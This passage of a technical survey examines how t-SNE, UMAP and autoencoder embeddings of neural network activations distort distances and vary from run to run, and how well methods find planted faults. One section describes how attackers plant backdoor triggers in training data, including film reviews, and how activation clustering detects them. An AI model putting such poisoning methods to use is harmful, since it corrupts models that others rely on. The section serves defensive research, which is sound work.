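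If more than three points are all equally far apart, t-SNE's objective is lowest when the embedding puts them all in the same place. Their affinities are all equal, so only an embedding with equal distances can match them, and four or more points in a plane have equal distances only if they coincide. Li and Mossel proved a similar collapse for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, assuming a fixed width $\sigma$. In practice the perplexity setting narrows the widths and magnifies tiny differences in distance, and in their 20-dimensional experiment the points formed a broad cloud instead of collapsing. The arrangement of points within that cloud is not evidence of structure in the data.

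### Noise and neighbour order

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the cancellation also has a benefit. Independent noise spread over many dimensions adds almost the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes that amount. In the example with two pairs, noise spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions might add 20 to each squared distance on average. The amount added would vary by only about 1 between distances, much less than the gap between the original values of 1 and 9. The silhouette score would fall from 0.667 to about 0.15, even though the underlying pairs had not changed.

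The same property explains why Arora and colleagues' ten Gaussian clusters appear clearly in the picture. Their centres are half a radius apart, so points in different clusters are only about 6 per cent further apart than points in the same cluster, which gives the data a silhouette score of about 0.06. We would want a visualization method to show these clusters clearly, but doing so also exaggerates their separation as measured by the silhouette score.

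Adding a constant also preserves the order of the distances, so each point's nearest neighbour stays the same. The impostor made from the blood cells had the same ranking of neighbours as the real data, and its tree of nested clusters had the same structure. A reader who concludes from the t-SNE picture that certain cells belong together would be equally right about both data sets, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the groups are far apart.

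An evaluator can use a t-SNE plot to find a group of similar images that the model misclassifies, as long as the plot groups the images correctly. But the plot does not show the actual distances needed to judge how much noise would push an image's activations into another class.

### The dispute over single-cell data

Biologists have argued about the same issue with real data. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared measurements of gene activity in individual cells with their two-dimensional embeddings. For each cell, they found the 30 nearest neighbours in the original data and in the embedding, then calculated the Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no cells in common. For t-SNE and UMAP, the average distance was consistently above 0.7, the value at which the two lists share about 14 cells.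 The embeddings also poorly preserved the ranking of which cell types were most similar, with correlations of 0.4 or less.

Chari and Pachter also argue from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20 per cent would require at least 1,842 dimensions. This overstates the lemma, which gives a number of dimensions that is always sufficient, even though a particular data set may need far fewer. Their measurements are better evidence of distortion than this argument.

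For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter built Picasso, an autoencoder with an added objective that fits the data to any chosen outline, and used it to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. They then measured how well each picture preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them. PCA preserved these best, and the elephant preserved them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP or better. They concluded that such embeddings are counterproductive for exploring data.

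Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these measurements on the same three data sets. They objected that both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve, and added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters, using the ten nearest neighbours.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of classifying a cell by its neighbours in the picture | Above 90% | Below 62% |
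| Original neighbours that are still neighbours in the picture | Above 15% | Below 5% |

t-SNE and UMAP also had silhouette scores more than 0.3 higher. The cell-type labels came from earlier cluster analyses, which might have favoured methods that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

This convincingly answers the claim that t-SNE and UMAP plots are as arbitrary as a plot shaped like an elephant. However, every method kept fewer than 40 per cent of the cells' nearest neighbours, which agrees with Chari and Pachter's finding. A cell's neighbours in the plot are usually of the right type, but most of them are not the cells that were closest to it in the data.

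Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor standard, while Bergam and colleagues would call the increase exaggeration. Both descriptions fit, because noise in many dimensions lowers the silhouette score of real clusters, and t-SNE would show the same clusters with or without that noise.

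The two groups seem to disagree on one factual point. Chari and Pachter report that predicting a cell's label from its neighbours was consistently less accurate in two dimensions than in the original space, while Lause and colleagues found similar or higher accuracy in two dimensions. Both findings may be correct, because the first group used 50 neighbours and the second used ten, and their data sets were partly different.

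Both groups agree that two-dimensional plots distort distances and that researchers should not base calculations on the plots. Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the original data. De Bodt and colleagues side with Lause and colleagues, and point out that clustering attracts less criticism even though it also involves subjective choices and arguably distorts the data more by forcing every point into a group.

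### Activations and autoencoders

The cancellation in t-SNE's formula applies to activation vectors as to any other points. But an exact impostor data set requires adding the same constant to all squared distances, which takes $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ points. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues usually embedded 2,000 images from layers of 512 or 1,000 units. An exact impostor would need 1,999 dimensions, so layers of that size can contain only approximate ones. Independent noise in 512 units can produce an approximate impostor because the amount it adds to each squared distance varies by only about 6 per cent between pairs.

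The silhouette score of the activation vectors themselves still shows how strong the clusters are, and PCA is a second check. In the example with two pairs, the first principal component holds 89 per cent of the variance before 1,000 is added and 34 per cent afterwards. If noise has lowered both the silhouette score and the first component's share of the variance, the neighbourhood hit in activation space can still show that the classes form groups.

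The bound on outliers holds for activation vectors without any such restriction. For example, a t-SNE plot could not show how extreme the very long first-position vectors in Ning and colleagues' language models are. An evaluator looking for unusual inputs should therefore measure distances in activation space. UMAP has no corresponding theorem, and it placed some stray points very far out in Ning and colleagues' plots.

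An autoencoder's loss involves no normalised affinities, so neither the cancellation nor the bound of 3.266 applies. Arora and colleagues' guarantee does not apply either, so even widely separated clusters could overlap in an autoencoder's embedding. The limits that hold for any picture still apply, because they depend on the number of output dimensions and not on how a method chooses the positions.

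An extra term in an autoencoder's loss can also dictate the embedding's overall shape, as Picasso shows. Pardo and colleagues' Gaussian penalty does this mildly by favouring a round cloud. No one has yet proved how much of the arrangement of points in activation space an autoencoder's embedding keeps, so an evaluator has to measure it for each trained autoencoder, for example by counting how many of each point's nearest neighbours are still its nearest neighbours in the embedding.

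## Whether repeated runs give the same embedding

An evaluator can measure how well an embedding preserves the activation vectors, but the result describes one run of the reduction method, and another run may arrange the points differently. When researchers call a method reproducible, they may mean any of four things:

- Another team can follow the description and obtain the same embedding from the same activations.
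- The same activations give a similar embedding under a new seed.
- The method can place new inputs in an existing embedding without recomputing it.
- A retrained network gives a similar embedding.

Pardo and colleagues argue that their autoencoder can handle new inputs immediately, while t-SNE and similar methods have to be rerun. They describe the autoencoder and its training in enough detail for another team to repeat the procedure, but they report no repeated runs. An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second one trained on the same activations might produce a different map.

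### Repeating the procedure exactly

If all of a program's randomness comes from a seed, two runs with the same seed should be identical. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, tested this by running the standard UMAP software five times with the same seed on each of 66 data sets. On each data set, the five runs produced bit-for-bit identical coordinates.

Making runs exactly repeatable makes UMAP slower. UMAP normally uses several processor threads that all update the same coordinates, so the result depends on which thread goes first. With a seed, it uses a single thread. Runs then took a median of 1.66 times as long, and on a data set of 56,962 cells the time rose from 15 to 49 seconds. Nobody can recreate an unseeded run exactly, so an evaluator who publishes one should save the coordinates.

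Even with a fixed seed, repeated runs may match exactly only on the same machine. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. A different processor or numerical library may add the same numbers in a different order, and a layout that is sensitive to small changes can magnify the difference.

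### The starting layout

Published code also lets another team change one part of a procedure and rerun the rest. In 2019 Becht and colleagues argued that UMAP preserves the overall arrangement of cells better than t-SNE and varies less from run to run. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, noticed that the t-SNE programs had started with the points placed at random, while UMAP had started with a rough layout from eigenvectors of the neighbour graph. They repeated the comparison with Becht and colleagues' code and data, trying both random and informed starts for each method.

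The three data sets had 320,000 to 820,000 cells. Kobak and Linderman measured reproducibility by embedding random subsamples of 200,000 cells and correlating their coordinates with those of the same cells in the full embedding, treating mirror images as equivalent. The table gives the average over three subsamples.

| Method and start | Samusik data | Wong data | Han data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, eigenvectors | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
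| UMAP, random | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

UMAP's apparent advantage over t-SNE came from its starting layout. Both methods gave poorly reproducible embeddings when they started from random layouts. Both did well on two data sets when given informed starting layouts, and t-SNE did better on the third.

The low scores could partly reflect rotation, which this measure penalises. If the points spread equally in both directions, a copy of the picture rotated by a random angle would score about 0.64 on average, because the average of $|\cos\theta|$ is $2/\pi$. The scores for random starts are much lower, so the arrangement almost certainly changed too. Random starts also preserved distances less well. On the Samusik data, the correlation between distances in the original data and in the picture, which rotation cannot affect,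 was 0.70 for UMAP with the informed start and 0.41 with the random one.

Kobak and Linderman show how the starting layout affects the result, using 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears. PCA and the eigenvector method each recovered the circle, and t-SNE and UMAP preserved it when started from either result. t-SNE and UMAP pull near neighbours together but have little influence on the overall arrangement. Agreement between runs that share an informed start is therefore weak evidence that the clusters are in the right places relative to one another.

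### Variation from seed to seed

The variation between seeds also depends on the data. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with default settings on 31 data sets, 1,000 times on most of them and ten times on the largest. They aligned each picture with the one from the first run and measured the remaining distance between the two, which varied greatly between data sets. On one called circles-3D, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. In Ning and colleagues' reruns on LLaMa's activations, the main separation always appeared, but only some runs had extreme stray points.

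Small differences between runs can have large effects if a later step uses the coordinates. Chen, Xue and colleagues embedded the 56,962 cells five times without a seed and applied the same clustering program to each embedding. Distances between points agreed well across runs, with a median rank correlation of 0.94. Yet about 21 per cent of the cells changed cluster between two runs, even after the researchers matched the clusters as well as possible, and the number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45. Their version of UMAP raised the distance correlation to 0.999, but 22 per cent of the cells still changed cluster. PlaneSpot also clusters points using embedding coordinates, as did Zahavy and colleagues in their analysis of game-playing agents, so both sets of clusters need to be checked across repeated runs.

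A single point can also be unstable in an otherwise stable picture, which matters to an evaluator looking for stray points. *GhostUMAP* (2024) measures this in one run by adding clones of each point, called ghosts. Jung, Fujiwara and Jo (2025), in *GhostUMAP2*, extended the method to include variation in the starting positions. A ghost has the same high-dimensional vector as the original point but starts at a random place within a distance $r$ of it and receives its own random pushes. The original points act on the ghosts, but the ghosts do not act on anything, so the picture stays the same. If a point ends at $y_i$ and its ghosts end at $g_{i1}, g_{i2}, \ldots$, its instability is

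$$d_i=\max_k\|y_i-g_{ik}\|$$

The point counts as stable if $d_i$ is no larger than a limit $d$ that the user chooses. Each axis of the picture runs from 0 to 1. By default, each point has 16 ghosts and $r$ is 0.1. In most of the data sets that Jung and colleagues examined, over 90 per cent of the points had a $d_i$ below 0.01. Typically, about 1 per cent of the points had a $d_i$ above 0.1.

In an embedding of clothing images, UMAP placed one bag among the pullovers, coats and shirts, but its ghosts landed in the cluster of bags. If this happened in an embedding of activations, an evaluator could mistake the stray point for a model error. A dress had ghosts in both the dress and trouser clusters. Five of its neighbours in the original data were dresses and nine were trousers, so the instability reflected a real ambiguity.

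A version that drops the ghosts of settled points takes about five times as long as ordinary UMAP, far less time than hundreds of reruns. But the ghosts never move the original points, so they cannot show whether a whole cluster would be placed elsewhere in another run.

Few studies have measured whether autoencoders trained from different seeds produce the same embedding. Pardo and colleagues' objective allows the embeddings to differ. It rewards accurate reconstruction and codes that form a round Gaussian cloud. Rotating the cloud changes neither the reconstruction nor the cloud's shape, provided that the decoder reverses the rotation. If the cloud is exactly Gaussian, the same is true of a twist, which turns each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre.

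Suppose an autoencoder gives two inputs the codes $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, which are 1 unit apart. A twist that turns the outer point by 90 degrees and leaves the inner one in place gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, which are 2.24 apart. A sufficiently flexible encoder and decoder could produce either arrangement with the same loss. Training may favour one of them, but an evaluator would have to train several autoencoders to find out. An exact PCA calculation, however, always gives the same axes, apart from their signs, unless two eigenvalues are equal.

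### Changing the settings

A new seed affects how t-SNE or UMAP arranges the points, whereas a new perplexity or number of neighbours changes the relationships that the method tries to preserve. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) use this distinction to find out why expected clusters are missing from a picture. They compute two scores on the graph of neighbours, before the method draws anything. The precision of a point is the share of its total link weight that goes to points of its own class. With $w_{ij}$ as the weight of the link between points $i$ and $j$,

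$$\text{precision}_i=\frac{\sum_{j\,\text{in the same class}}w_{ij}}{\sum_{j}w_{ij}}$$

If a point has two links to its own class, with weights 1 and 0.8, and one link to another class, with weight 0.2, its precision is 0.9. Precision tends to rise as the number of neighbours falls, so recall, the share of a point's class that it links to, is also used.

If precision is low, the graph already mixes the classes, and trying more seeds is unlikely to help. If both scores are high but the picture mixes or splits the classes, the problem is in the layout, and a different start may correct it.

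Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaLens*, studied a single setting, $\lambda$, in a version of t-SNE that takes a graph as its input. For each point, the program raises the probabilities $p_i$ of its neighbours to a power $\gamma$ and divides by $\lambda$:

$$\tilde p_i=\frac{p_i^{\gamma}}{\lambda},\qquad\text{with }\gamma\text{ chosen so that }\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}=\lambda$$

For a point with two neighbours whose probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, different values of $\lambda$ have the following effect.

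| $\lambda$ | $\gamma$ | First neighbour | Second neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6.25 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When $\lambda$ exceeds a point's number of neighbours, the order of those neighbours reverses, and the program attracts the point most strongly to its weakest neighbour. Points can have different numbers of neighbours, so the same $\lambda$ may reverse the order in one part of the graph but not in another.

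The researchers tried 16 values of $\lambda$ on six graphs, including citation networks and a neighbour graph of handwritten digits. They kept the seed and the starting positions the same. Some layouts kept moving as $\lambda$ increased, some settled early and others hardly moved. With random starts, layouts differed between seeds by roughly 17 to 27 per cent of their typical radius. If each value of $\lambda$ had used a different random start, this variation would have obscured the effect of $\lambda$.

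Wang and colleagues also looked for the $\lambda$ that best preserved known classes. Trying only four values gave at least 98.5 per cent of the best score found by trying all 16. This saves time, but an evaluator who chooses a setting because it separates the classes cannot treat that separation as independent evidence about the model.

Results computed without the plot can be less sensitive to the settings. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) finds representative points by applying PageRank to UMAP's neighbour graph. PageRank gives a point a high score if other high-scoring points link to it. On two collections of 60,000 images, its rankings had an average correlation of about 0.95 as the number of neighbours varied from 5 to 100.

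### Placing new inputs

An explicit encoder, such as the one Sainburg and colleagues trained for UMAP, always gives the same activation vector the same position because its weights stay fixed after training. Training it again with another seed could produce an encoder that places the same vectors elsewhere.

Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*, developed a way to add an encoder to any existing embedding, including one from t-SNE. They train an autoencoder whose two-number codes have to match the embedding's positions $z_i$ almost exactly:

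$$\min_{f,g}\;\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-g(f(x_i))\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\|f(x_i)-z_i\|^2\le\varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $g$ is the decoder and $\varepsilon$ is a very small tolerance. The encoder can then place held-out inputs in the embedding, and the decoder's reconstruction error estimates how much information about them the embedding keeps. As a check, the researchers used a PCA embedding of handwritten digits and an autoencoder without non-linear layers. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was the same as PCA's.

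Training can vary with the random starting weights, so Chang and colleagues train several autoencoders for each embedding, discard those that miss the tolerance and summarise the errors of the rest. This accounts for randomness in the autoencoders, but the embedding they copy may itself come from an unusual seed. The autoencoders are also matched to the embedding only at the training points, so two encoders can match on all of these points and still place a new input differently. An evaluator should therefore compare where several encoders put the same held-out inputs.

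They propose using the held-out error to choose settings and methods. A low error means the decoder can recover much of the activation vector from two numbers. Distances in the picture can still be inaccurate, because a decoder can also undo stretching.

*Visual Exploration of Neural Network Projection Stability* (Bredius, Tian and Telea, 2022) tests encoders by changing the input data in controlled steps and showing how the points move. An encoder may turn a small change in the activations into a large movement of the point, so this test is useful before interpreting the path of a noisy or adversarial image.

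### Retraining the network

Pardo and colleagues trained their digit classifier again on noisy images and mapped its new activations, but this changed the training data as well as the weights. None of these studies compares embeddings of networks that differ only in their random seeds. An evaluator who attributes a pattern to an architecture or a training set needs this comparison, because the pattern may appear in only one set of trained weights.

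An explicit encoder does not help with this, because it depends on the order of the units. Suppose a retrained network is identical to the old one except that two units are swapped. In the two-unit PCA example, an input with activations $(2,1)$ was mapped to 0.67. After the swap its activations are $(1,2)$, and the old encoder maps it to −0.67, although the network's output has not changed. t-SNE and UMAP do not have this problem, because the swap does not change the distances between activation vectors.

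Retraining a network changes much more than the order of its units. A proper test would train several networks that differ only in their seeds and embed each one's activations several times. After aligning the embeddings, an evaluator could compare the average distance between embeddings of the same network with the average distance between embeddings of different networks. If these were 0.20 and 0.22, nearly all the variation would come from the reduction method, whereas if they were 0.20 and 0.60, retraining would have changed the embedding substantially.

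### Stable embeddings can still be wrong

An embedding can be the same across runs without being faithful to the activations. For example, a program that ignored the activations and arranged the inputs in a circle by file name would give the same picture for every seed and every retrained network.

Nylund and colleagues give a more realistic example, using points drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which has no clusters. The UMAP embeddings showed denser and sparser areas that do not exist in the distribution. The median of 1,000 aligned runs was almost identical to a single run, because every run used the same sample and reproduced its accidental irregularities. An analyst who tried many seeds would therefore have become more confident in a false pattern.

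They therefore recommend adding noise to the data before each run and taking the median position of each point. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the false patterns with little effect on average quality scores across the 31 data sets. With more noise, the median embeddings preserved neighbours less well but did better on several measures of overall structure.

Different disturbances to the data expose different weaknesses in dimensionality reduction methods. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) remove points, add outliers or add noise in increasing amounts, and measure at each step how well the new embedding preserves the disturbed data. t-SNE did well on the original data, but some disturbances could change the visible clusters and paths in its embedding. MDS sometimes preserved the data better after a disturbance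 than before.

These tests still miss errors that a method makes on every sample, such as the well-separated clusters that t-SNE draws from Bergam and colleagues' impostor data.

### A procedure for reporting stability

An evaluator should first write down the claim that the embedding is meant to support, such as "most of the errors lie in one cluster", and a rule for deciding whether a given embedding supports it. The evaluator can then test the claim with the following steps.

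1. **Record the run.** Save the activations, the final coordinates, the seed, the starting layout, all settings, the software versions and the type of processor. Run the program twice with the same seed and check that the coordinates match.
2. **Change the seed.** Choose 20 seeds in advance and report all the results, once with the informed start and once with random starts. If the claim holds in all 20 runs, up to 14 per cent of seeds could still contradict it, at 95 per cent confidence.
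3. **Change the settings.** Halve and double the perplexity or the number of neighbours, one setting at a time, with the same seed and starting layout.
4. **Disturb the data.** Embed random subsamples of 90 per cent of the inputs, and separately add slight noise to the activations. Measure how many original neighbours each embedding keeps, as well as whether the claim holds.
5. **Test the encoder, if there is one.** Train it from several seeds, align the resulting maps and compare the positions of held-out inputs.
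6. **Retrain the network.** Train five networks that differ only in their seeds and embed each with five reduction seeds. This gives 50 pairs of embeddings from the same network and 250 pairs from different networks to compare.
7. **Check for false structure.** Embed random Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance as the activation vectors. If separate groups appear there too, similar groups in the real embedding are poor evidence of clusters. Test the claim on the original activation vectors as well.

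The results are easiest to interpret as counts. Suppose the claim holds for 20 of 20 seeds and 19 of 20 subsamples, but for only one of five retrained networks. The pattern could still help someone debug that network, but it would be a poor reason to choose one architecture over another.

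## Tests with faults planted in the data or the model

An embedding can be stable across seeds and retrained networks and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. Researchers measure how often a diagnosis is right by planting a fault and checking whether a method finds it. Most of these tests run a clustering program on the reduced activations instead of having a person examine them, so the scores don't measure whether the groups it flags help people.

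### Hidden triggers in training data

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, planted backdoors in neural networks. To plant one, an attacker takes examples of one class, puts the same small mark (the trigger) on each, labels them as another class and adds them to the training set. The trained network works normally except on inputs with the trigger. The researchers poisoned three data sets this way: handwritten digits, film reviews and photographs of traffic signs.

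Their defence, activation clustering, assumes that the network gives a poisoned image and a genuine one the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. For each label, the program uses independent component analysis (ICA) to reduce each image's activations in the last hidden layer to ten numbers. ICA is a linear method like PCA, but it looks for components that vary independently instead of directions of greatest variance. $k$-means clustering then divides the resulting points into two groups, each around its own centre.

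The clustering always finds two groups, even in clean data, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. The most reliable rule was to train a new network without one of the groups and then use it to classify the excluded images. The group's score is $l/p$, where $l$ is the number of excluded images that get their original label and $p$ is the number that get the most common other label. A group with a score below 1 is considered poisoned.

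The digit 0 shows the whole procedure.

1. The researchers added 9s with a trigger to the images labelled 0, so that they made up 15 per cent of that class, and trained a network on everything.
2. They reduced the activations of all the images labelled 0 to ten components, and $k$-means split them into groups of 85 and 15 per cent. Without poison, the split was 47 to 53.
3. A new network, trained without the suspect group, classified 90 per cent of it as 9s and 1 per cent as 0s. The score was 0.01, compared with 15.18 for clean data.
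4. To repair the model, they gave the flagged images their original label, 9, and continued training. They tested this step on a network with 33 per cent poison. On a mixture of clean and triggered test images, the error for the digit 0 fell from 35.2 to 1.0 per cent. The repair took 14 epochs, and training from scratch took 80.

With 10 per cent poison, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97 per cent of the digit images into poisoned and clean. The baseline, which applied the same reduction and clustering to the raw pixels, sorted only 58.6 per cent correctly. F1 scores are more informative here because calling every image clean would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The F1 score was 99.96 per cent for activations and 15.8 per cent for pixels. With 33 per cent poison, the baseline's F1 rose to 86.4 per cent. Activation clustering made no errors on the traffic signs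 and reviews.

The method also worked when the researchers merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, which might have split by digit rather than into poisoned and clean images. They suggest that the network did not need to tell these digits apart, whereas it had learned to distinguish the poisoned images' original class from the target class. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also published in 2018, looks for poisoned examples along the direction of greatest variance, and reports that such statistics work on a network's activations but not on the data itself.

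Rules that take less computation to decide whether a class is poisoned were less reliable. Poison usually raised the silhouette score of the two groups, but for warning signs the score was 0.09 with and without poison. Some clean classes split 70 to 30, which a rule based on group size could misclassify as heavily poisoned.

Later tests were much less favourable. In *PiDAn* (2022), activation clustering with a threshold of 0.10 found more than half of the poisoned classes but also flagged about half of the clean ones, and higher thresholds missed more of the poisoned classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the activations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle. *FLARE* (2024) used t-SNE to compare layers and found that no single layer consistently separates poisoned from clean images. For some attacks the separation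 appeared in earlier layers and faded in later ones, so a defence that uses only the last hidden layer could miss it.

The original tests were also easy by later standards, as are many tests of backdoor defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. When they retested a selection on harder data and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

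### Weak subgroups and retraining

A classifier can also do badly on part of a class without any attack. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents GEORGE, a method for finding such subgroups without subgroup labels and then improving the classifier's accuracy on them.

Two of their four data sets had planted faults. In U-MNIST, the task is to separate digits below 5 from the rest, and the researchers removed 95 per cent of the 8s. In the Waterbirds benchmark, 95 per cent of land birds appear on land and 95 per cent of water birds on water, so a network can learn to rely on the background. The other two data sets had natural subgroups with known labels. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, only 6 per cent of the blond people are men. In ISIC, a collection of skin images, about half of the benign cases contain a coloured patch that makes them easy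 to recognise.

GEORGE trains an ordinary network, reduces its last hidden layer's activations and clusters each class separately. It uses the silhouette score to choose between reducing with UMAP and reducing to a single number, the "loss component", which is the part of the activation vector perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. It then trains a second network to lower the loss on whichever cluster currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for ISIC, where the figures are AUROC and the subgroup is benign cases that needed a biopsy.

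| Data | Reduction | Worst subgroup, before → after | Overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | UMAP, 2 dimensions | 93.9 → 95.7 | 98.7 → 98.1 |
| Waterbirds | Loss component, 1 dimension | 63.3 → 76.2 | 97.3 → 95.7 |
| CelebA | Loss component, 1 dimension | 40.3 → 53.7 | 95.7 → 94.6 |
| ISIC | UMAP, 2 dimensions | 0.875 → 0.876 | 0.957 → 0.927 |

The paper's headline gain of 22 points comes from a variant of the Waterbirds test. Sohoni and colleagues used held-out images to decide which stage of training to keep, and in this variant the rare combinations were more common among those images. Accuracy on the worst subgroup was 83.3 per cent, compared with 60.7 per cent for the ordinary network.

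Both large gains in the table came from the loss component. As Sohoni and colleagues point out, using this component essentially means selecting the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. UMAP added 1.8 points on U-MNIST and almost nothing on ISIC, so these results are weak evidence that a two-dimensional embedding helps repair a classifier.

UMAP did produce purer groups, however. On U-MNIST, 8s made up 1.2 per cent of their class but 54 per cent of the best-matching cluster, which contained 74 per cent of all the 8s. On CelebA, with the loss component, the best cluster for blond men contained 88 per cent of them, but they made up only 14 per cent of the cluster, which was mostly women. Retraining with the true subgroup labels raised accuracy on the worst CelebA subgroup to 89.3 per cent, so poor clusters probably account for much of the shortfall.

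The results on skin images show that correctly identifying a model's weakness may not lead to a repair. In 70 per cent of runs, GEORGE found a cluster consisting mostly of benign cases that had needed a biopsy. The network's AUROC was 0.957 overall but only 0.875 for these cases, which a clinic would want to know before choosing a threshold. Retraining did not help, even with the true labels for cases without a patch, and Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these cases are harder to classify.

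### Planted blind spots

SpotCheck measures how many planted faults a method misses and how many of its alarms are false, which a test with one known fault cannot do. Plumb and colleagues built it, along with PlaneSpot, a method that clusters a two-dimensional embedding together with the classifier's confidence. SpotCheck generates simple images of coloured shapes and trains a network to say whether a square is present. Each blind spot is a combination of five to seven features, such as an orange striped square on a noisy background with text. The researchers mislabelled every training image that contained a chosen combination. The networks were then about 99 per cent accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

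They made 100 such networks with one to three blind spots each. A flagged group counted as a match if at least 80 per cent of its images belonged to one blind spot, and a blind spot counted as found if its matching groups together contained at least 80 per cent of its images. They repeated the test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50 per cent.

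| Method | Source of the activations | Dimensions | Blind spots found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Tested network | 2, plus confidence | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | Tested network | All | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 128, by PCA | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | A separate, robustly trained network | All | 43% | 3% | 9% |

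CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. Plumb and colleagues suggest that it helped Domino more on photographs than on shapes because photographs are closer to CLIP's training data.

PlaneSpot did best on both kinds of image, but much of its success came from the confidence coordinate. In 20 separate networks used for tuning, it found 57 per cent of the blind spots without that coordinate and 95 per cent when the coordinate was given its best weight. A person looking at the embedding alone might therefore miss many groups that PlaneSpot can find.

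All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had more of them. They often failed because they merged several blind spots into one group. Most methods also did worse on rarer, more specific combinations, and all had trouble with blind spots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Domino beat PlaneSpot on photographs when the network had only one broadly defined blind spot, so a benchmark limited to such cases would have ranked them differently.

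### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

PlaneSpot came last on a larger benchmark, dcbench, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 886 test cases, each with a trained image classifier and known weak groups. Some groups come from a misleading correlation in the training data, some from a shortage of examples and some from wrong labels. The score is the share of a flagged group's ten most typical images that belong to the known group.

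| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD, the researchers' own method, links each image to its nearest neighbours among CLIP's activation vectors, without reducing their dimensionality, and looks for a set of images with high loss and many links to one another. The two best methods both use CLIP, which may explain part of the reversal, since dcbench consists of photographs. The scoring also differs, because SpotCheck requires a method to recover most of a blind spot, whereas ten typical images are enough here.

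Without planting a fault, Yu and colleagues also tried the methods on a BERT language model trained to recognise toxic comments. The model classified 90.9 per cent of the non-toxic comments correctly. Its accuracy was 60.8 per cent on the group that MCSD flagged but 96.5 per cent on the group that PlaneSpot flagged, so PlaneSpot had picked comments that the model classified more accurately than average.

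The most recent comparison is in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). Its method works only on "concept bottleneck" networks, which first predict concepts that people have named, such as the size of a bird, and then predict the class from those concepts. The method clusters the network's misclassified images by their concept scores. The comparison includes GEORGE, plain $k$-means and *HiBug2* (2025), which looks for combinations of named attributes on which a model does badly. The table again gives the share of the ten most typical images that belong to the known weak group. The first five methods examined an ordinary network.

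| Data | $k$-means | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE, concept network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 5% | 34% | 25% | 53% | 83% |
| CelebA | 20% | 25% | 55% | 60% | 61% | 84% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 12% | 7% | 64% | 40% | 75% | 91% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 5% | 0% | 33% | 55% | 44% | 100% |

CB-SLICE has the highest scores, but it needs a special concept network and training images with concept labels, which few evaluators have. On MetaShift, GEORGE and CB-SLICE scored about the same, 83 and 82 per cent, when both were run on one version of the concept network.

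A score based on ten images also overstates how well some methods work. Only 15 to 26 per cent of all the images in GEORGE's matching groups for the ordinary networks belonged to the known weak group. For Domino on Waterbirds, the figure was 5 per cent.

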